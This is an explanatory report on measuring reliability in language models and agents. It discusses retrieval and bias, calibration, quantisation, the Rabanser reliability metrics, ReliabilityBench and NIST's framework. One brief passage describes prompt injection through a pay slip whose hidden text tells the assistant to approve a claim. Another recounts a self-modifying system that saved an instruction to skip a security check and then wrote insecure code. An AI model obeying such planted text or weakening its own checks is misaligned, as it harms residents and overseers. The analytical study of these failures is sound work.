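Retrieval usually makes answers more accurate when it finds the right passage, but it also brings any stereotypes in the retrieved text into the prompt.

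Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, built a collection of 64,142 single-sentence documents from bias datasets that each pair stereotyped sentences with ones that reverse the stereotype. For each BBQ question, they retrieved ten documents from the stereotyped half, the reversed half or the whole collection.

Their bias score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of counter-stereotypical ones, divided by the number of questions. For ambiguous questions, this equals BBQ's own bias score. The table shows scores, in per cent, for ambiguous questions about gender.

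| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Whole collection | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias score of all 16 models tested. Qwen 72B had almost no bias without documents but scored 12.2 with them, which a test of the model alone would not have predicted. Zhang and colleagues report that reversed documents lowered bias in every model, but their table shows small rises for o4-mini and two Qwen models. Documents from the whole collection raised the score in eight models and lowered it in the other eight.

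The effect was usually weaker when the question's text contained the answer. Mistral was an exception, with a rise from 0.5 to 14.1 on those questions. The documents are an extreme case, since they all come from datasets built to study bias. A benefits office's leaflets would contain little biased text, but a collection of old case notes might have more.

Zhang and colleagues found that DPO robustly reduced these biases, whereas instructions and examples in the prompt worked less well among so much retrieved text. In Li and colleagues' experiments, DPO made models more likely to agree with stereotypes. Whether DPO reduces or increases bias probably depends on which replies the training data label as better.

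Retrieved text can also make a model too confident. *NOVA* (2026) measured the confidence models state in words, first with only the correct passage in the prompt and then with other passages added alongside it. Passages that contradicted the correct one damaged calibration most. Unhelpful passages on the same topic also raised confidence.

Completely irrelevant passages raised the expected calibration error (ECE) only moderately, but they made confidence much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this, fell by 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 15.7% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. An office that sends its least confident replies to caseworkers would then catch fewer mistakes.

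*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration depended mainly on whether any retrieved passage contained the answer. It was very good when one of ten passages did and worse when none did. When one passage contained the answer, increasing the number of unhelpful passages from nine to nineteen made no significant difference.

This seems to conflict with *NOVA*'s finding that extra passages do harm, but *NOVA* started with the correct passage alone, whereas the other study started with nine unhelpful passages already present. Most of the harm may come from the first few extra passages. The two papers also used different sources of confidence, and the 2025 paper found that no single source was best in every setting.

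The office would therefore need to choose its source of confidence and its threshold again after adding retrieval. It should also measure calibration separately for questions where the search found the right leaflet and those where it did not, because the average could hide overconfidence in the second group.

### Compression

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 13 billion weights takes about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 6.5 at 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so quantisation rounds the weights, and the rounding errors may affect some abilities more than others.

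*Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods of compressing Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model, to 8, 4 and 3 bits. AWQ uses sample inputs to find the weights that matter most and protects them, while GPTQ adjusts the rounding to keep each layer's output close to the original.

At 8 bits, GPTQ and AWQ both kept the model's scores close to the original on every test. At 4 bits, accuracy on MMLU still hardly changed with either method, but GPTQ lowered accuracy on AdvGLUE++, a set of deliberately altered questions, by more than 10% and made the model much worse on questions beyond its knowledge. AWQ largely preserved performance on both, a difference that testing on MMLU alone would have mostly missed.

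Fairness changed unevenly as compression increased. Lu and colleagues had the model predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared its predictions and errors across groups. With GPTQ compression, the fairness score fell at 4 bits but was high again at 3. A high score does not necessarily mean good predictions, because a model that predicted a low income for everyone would treat all groups equally.

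The study also combined the answers of several compressed versions of the model by discarding refusals and taking a majority vote. This beat the uncompressed model by up to 5.8%, but running several versions reduces the savings from compression. The study did not measure calibration or factual recall.

### Choosing between configurations

Since a change can improve one facet and harm another, the office has to choose between whole configurations. The numbers below are invented. Generalisation is accuracy on questions in residents' own words, and factuality is accuracy on questions in the leaflets' wording. Social bias is the percentage of replies that stay the same when only the name changes, and calibration is 100 minus the ECE in percentage points. Higher is better in every column.

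| Configuration | Generalisation | Social bias | Calibration | Factuality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: model and prompt only | 74 | 98 | 90 | 78 | 85 |
| B: A with retrieval | 84 | 96 | 86 | 90 | 89 |
| C: B with fine-tuning on old letters | 92 | 90 | 88 | 94 | 91 |

The office should first discard any configuration that another one matches or beats on every facet. All three configurations remain after this step. A compressed copy of B that scored 82, 96, 84 and 89 would be discarded unless its lower cost mattered, and in that case the table would need a column for cost.

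With equal weights, C has the highest average. But the office may consider some failures unacceptable however good the other scores are. If it requires at least 95 for social bias and 85 for factuality, C fails the first requirement and A fails the second, so the office chooses B.

The average favours C because its gains elsewhere make up for its lower score on social bias. The difference between 96 and 90 may look small, but it means that changing the name changes 10% of C's replies and only 4% of B's. The office could give social bias more weight instead of setting a minimum. If w is the weight on social bias and the other three facets share the rest equally, B beats C when

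6w > (1 − w) × (8 + 2 + 4) ÷ 3, which gives w > 0.44

Social bias would therefore need about 44% of the total weight. Even then, a version of C with higher scores on the other facets could win again, whereas a minimum level rules it out whatever its other scores. Weights work better for choosing among configurations that meet every minimum, because the office can then accept a loss on one facet for a gain on another.

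The office should set the minimum levels before it sees the scores, or it may be tempted to lower them for a configuration it already likes. If no configuration passes, the office could limit the assistant to simpler questions and retest it on those.

It also needs enough test questions to tell whether a configuration really passes. If B's 96 comes from 500 pairs of questions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points, so the true figure could be below the minimum of 95. With 1,500 pairs, the margin shrinks to about 1 point.

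## Other ways to divide reliability, and what four facets leave out

The benefits office can set minimum levels only for the failures it measures, and the four facets leave out several that could matter to it. Si and colleagues list some of these: adversarial examples that people or AI systems find by probing a model for weaknesses, malicious prompts, and toxic or hallucinated text.

One kind of malicious prompt is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. A resident might upload a pay slip with an instruction in tiny print to approve the claim. Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 on a fixed dataset of deliberately altered questions, whereas an attacker can keep changing the wording until something works.

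Hallucination is on the list even though factuality is one of the four facets. Si and colleagues tested factuality with short answers, so they did not measure how often GPT-3 invents details in text as long as a letter.

Their scoring also leaves out variation between runs and the severity of errors, neither of which they list. They sampled ten answers to each question for one of their confidence measures, but did not report how often GPT-3 would get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Their accuracy scores count every wrong answer equally, whatever its severity.

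### Four dimensions from safety-critical engineering

Both omissions matter more for agents, because an agent can issue a refund or delete a file as well as give a wrong answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making define reliability, and found four recurring concerns:

- Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
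- Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change.
- Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how much harm it does when it fails.

They use "safety" only in this narrow sense and leave out deliberate attacks, so their scheme does not fill the first gap that Si and colleagues list. They also accept that reliability could be divided in other ways. Their division has a clearer origin than the four facets, which seem to have been linked to safety research after the facets were listed.

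They measure the four dimensions with twelve metrics, each from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

### Consistency between runs

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and find the share of runs that succeed, p. The score is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest (0.25) when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

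An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has a p of 0.8 and scores 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that succeeds in one of five also scores 0.36, because (−0.6)² is the same. An agent that always fails scores 1. This is intended, because the metric measures repeatability separately from success.

Suppose two agents each have 60% accuracy on 100 tasks. The first solves the same 60 tasks every time and scores 1 for consistency, so an office could give it those tasks and do the other 40 itself. The second solves every task in three runs out of five and scores 0.04, so the office could not tell which attempts to trust.

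The metric can also fall when an agent improves. If an agent goes from one success in five to three in five on every task, its score drops from 0.36 to 0.04. Using only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task that an agent solves half the time at random should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

τ-bench introduced an alternative, pass^k, which is the probability that all k runs succeed. If runs are independent, an agent with an 80% success rate has a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and one with a 20% success rate has about 0.0003. This metric is closer to what a customer cares about, but it mixes consistency with ability.

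Rabanser and colleagues also compare the steps an agent takes across runs. Suppose the benefits assistant looks up a resident's record, checks the income rule and writes a reply, but on the next run it checks the rule first. It scores 1 for its choice of actions because it used each action equally often in both runs. It scores only 0.33 for their order because turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits. Another metric measures variation in cost, time and the number of calls to outside software.

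### Robustness as a ratio

The robustness metrics compare accuracy under changed conditions with ordinary accuracy:

robustness = changed accuracy ÷ ordinary accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

The generalisation gap is the difference between the same two quantities. Falls from 90% to 75% and from 30% to 15% both give a gap of 15 points, but the ratio is 0.83 for the first model and 0.50 for the second, which lost half its correct answers.

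The ratio also corrects the misleading comparison on QQP and PAWS, where Text-Curie-001 had a smaller gap than the main GPT-3 model despite being weaker. Text-Curie-001's ratio is 0.80, and the main model's is 0.88.

Like the gap, the ratio has to be reported with accuracy, because random guessing under both conditions gives a ratio of about 1. The cap at 1 also hides cases where the changed version was easier.

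Rabanser and colleagues apply the ratio to three kinds of change. They reword the request, often with typing errors and abbreviations. They change the format of data, for instance by replacing "14:00:00" with "2:00 PM". They also make software tools fail, for instance by having them time out. None of these changes tests how a model handles an unfamiliar subject or a misleading shortcut, so their measure of robustness covers less than Si and colleagues' generalisation.

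### Predictability and safety

After each task, the agent reviews its work and rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Rabanser and colleagues report calibration and discrimination separately, but their overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score.

That choice weakens their claim that the metrics are independent of accuracy. An agent that is right half the time and always gives a confidence of 0.5 has a predictability of 0.75. One that is right 90% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.91, although it is no better at telling its successes from its failures. Brier scores also closely followed accuracy in the 2024 comparison of chat models.

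Two agents can have the same accuracy and do very different amounts of harm. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, two file-management agents both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes misnames a folder, while the other permanently deletes documents. The safety score therefore combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the breach is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

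A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that does severe harm on 1% of its tasks and none on the others has a safety score of 0.99, which would raise almost any average. They treat safety as a separate hard constraint, much as the benefits office might set a minimum standard for social bias.

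But the safety score is also an average, so it can hide the same problem. Suppose two agents each do 100 tasks. One commits seven low-severity violations, and the other commits three low-severity violations and one high-severity violation. Both score 0.9825. An office would need to count the severe violations separately, as Rabanser and colleagues do in one of their charts.

Their severity scale is also lenient. A language model rates each error from 0 to 10, following instructions in which exposing personal information scores between 6 and 8, a range labelled "high". The researchers then convert scores above 5.5 and up to 8 to "medium", with a weight of 0.5. This may be one reason they found that most violations were of low or moderate severity.

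### What the tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. They ran every task five times.

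Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The separate metrics moved differently:

| Metric | Finding |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Low in all models; small models often equalled or beat large ones |
| Order of actions | Varied much more between runs than the choice of actions did |
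| Rewording | Some models lost much more accuracy than others, especially on GAIA |
| Changed formats and tool failures | Most models scored near the maximum |
| Calibration | Noticeably better in recent models, especially Claude models |
| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench; flat or worse on GAIA |
| Safety on τ-bench | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds the most common |

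Confidence scores can be better calibrated and still not be ready to use. On τ-bench, all the models were still overconfident. For all except Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, keeping only the most confident results raised accuracy no more than choosing results at random would have, and those two did only modestly better. A filter based on such scores would send the wrong cases to caseworkers.

The small gain in overall reliability is harder to interpret than the separate results. The predictability part tends to rise with accuracy, but outcome consistency can fall when an agent starts solving tasks it used to fail every time. Small models may also look consistent because they fail consistently. Rabanser and colleagues give this explanation for models whose consistency rose on GAIA's harder questions.

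The high scores for handling tool failures may be weak evidence of the agents' own ability. The researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing. In their published program outline, however, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it passes an error to the agent. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so if the experiments followed this outline, the agent would see an error in only about 2% of its calls.

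Rabanser and colleagues name several limits of their study. They used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. They also set sampling randomness to zero where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones they tested. Reasoning models do not offer that setting and ran with their defaults, so their consistency is harder to compare with that of other models.

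### Two objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a good enough model would also be reliable, but only if it were perfectly accurate. A model that is always right is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. The researchers say current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and they expect benchmark developers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below 100% accuracy, two equally accurate models can still differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time, as in the 60% example.

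The reply works for outcome consistency, on which those two agents score very differently, but less well for a predictability score that partly measures accuracy.

Another objection is that people do not always want more of each property. A brainstorming tool that gave the same list every time would disappoint its users. An agent that always follows the same steps is easier to audit but may cope worse with an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can reweight or drop a metric to suit their purpose. This is sensible, but the overall score then means different things in different uses.

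They also argue that the reliability an office needs depends on who sees the output first. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still help a caseworker who checks every draft, but it would be unacceptable if it sent decisions straight to residents.

### Testing several stresses at once

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests agents under combinations of problems that can occur together in real use, such as an oddly worded customer request and a failing booking system. Its main measure, R(k, ε, λ), is the share of tasks an agent completes in all k runs when the request is altered with strength ε and tools fail with intensity λ. At ε = 0.1, the alterations include synonyms and different date formats. At ε = 0.2, they also include irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request.

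The agent can word its replies and order its steps in any way, as long as the right meeting, ticket or booking exists at the end. A program checks this directly, which avoids the errors a language model might make as judge.

Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks with two runs per condition. On travel tasks without tool faults, one type of agent succeeded in 87.5% of single runs but in both runs only 75.0% of the time. Altering the requests cut Gemini's success rate from 96.9% (155 of 160 attempts) to 88.1% (141 of 160).

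Gupta also concludes that a simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, performs better under stress than one that also reflects on its failures. At the highest level of alteration, the simple agent succeeded in 72 of 80 attempts and the other in 69. A difference of three attempts, on only 20 tasks, is too small to support a general conclusion about how to build agents.

ReliabilityBench doesn't measure calibration, social bias or severity. Its advantage is that it puts the same agent under several stresses at once, whereas Si and colleagues run separate tests and Rabanser and colleagues apply each condition separately.

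### A wider list from a standards body

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats reliability as one part of a larger subject. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

1. valid and reliable
2. safe
3. secure and resilient
4. accountable and transparent
5. explainable and interpretable
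6. privacy-enhanced
7. fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats being "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It takes its definition of reliability, the ability to "perform as required, without failure", from an international standard, and this is close to the engineering definition. NIST discusses accuracy and robustness under the same heading and treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as the same thing.

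The list covers failures that fall outside all four facets. An assistant could give accurate, unbiased and well-calibrated answers and still reveal one resident's medical details to another, or leave a rejected applicant unable to find out why. NIST also warns that a system with little harmful bias can still be unfair if disabled people cannot use it. The guidance predates most current agents, and NIST is revising it.

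*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) follows NIST in listing reliability alongside safety, security, fairness, privacy and transparency. The survey covers systems that change their own instructions, memory or tools, and it also requires that improvements last and that earlier abilities not get worse. In one experiment it describes, faulty test tasks led a system to save an instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, a change that one round of tests before launch would not catch.

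The table shows what happens to each of the four facets in the three main alternatives.

| Facet | Rabanser and colleagues | ReliabilityBench | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Renamed robustness and narrowed | Renamed robustness and narrowed | Kept, under "valid and reliable" |
| Social bias | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, but separate from reliability |
| Calibration | Kept, as part of predictability | Dropped | No heading of its own |
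| Factuality | Mostly treated as task accuracy, outside the score | Replaced by task success | Renamed accuracy, under "valid and reliable" |
| Main additions | Consistency, severity of harm | Consistency, tool failures | Security, privacy, transparency and others |

### Whether social bias is a matter of reliability

Si and colleagues call fairness towards demographic groups a key facet of reliability, because using biased models can seriously harm people. NIST's definition gives this position some support where a system is required to treat people equally, as it is in a benefits office.

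NIST lists fairness separately from reliability, and Rabanser and colleagues avoid the word "trustworthiness" because it also covers fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. A biased system can be very dependable, as when an assistant rejects every claim from people with certain names and so scores 1, the maximum, for outcome consistency on those claims. Improving consistency would not remove that bias. Fairness also requires a choice between criteria that can conflict, whereas researchers can measure repeatability without making that choice.

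The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because Rabanser and colleagues' safety score also depends on rules that somebody has to choose. For τ-bench, the rules include checking a customer's identity and refunding the correct amount. An office could add a rule that a resident's name must not affect the outcome. But the judge reads one record at a time, so the office would still need a paired audit to detect most breaches.

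One part of social bias, unequal accuracy across groups, fits under reliability on either view. NIST suggests breaking accuracy down by segments of the data, which would show whether the assistant works less well for residents who write in Vietnamese. Stereotyped answers and unequal decisions are harder to classify, because they can occur even when accuracy is the same for every group.

### Whether factuality is a matter of reliability

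Si and colleagues say that wrong or outdated knowledge makes a model unreliable for tasks that depend on facts. People seem to use the word this way in ordinary speech too. Rabanser and colleagues themselves cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, meaning hallucinations, inaccuracies and the work of checking for them.

Yet they leave accuracy out of their reliability score, on the grounds that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. Measurement has a similar distinction between validity and reliability. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid, and its owner can correct for the error. Keeping accuracy separate also lets researchers check whether reliability has improved as fast as ability, which they could not do with a combined score.

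The comparison with the scale does not hold when users do not know about the error. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. The customer would have been no better off if the chatbot had given everyone the same wrong answer.

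They argue that calibration tests would have exposed this kind of failure, and that calibration and consistency tests could have given early warning about a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They did not run the tests on either system. A consistency test would not catch a chatbot that always gives the same wrong answer. A calibration test needs an answer key, so someone would still have to check the facts.

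Their own tests do cover factuality in one place. On GAIA, an agent breaks a safety rule if it presents false information as fact or invents something its sources do not support. This counts towards the safety score, which is excluded from the overall average, so an agent could make false statements more often without directly changing its overall reliability score.
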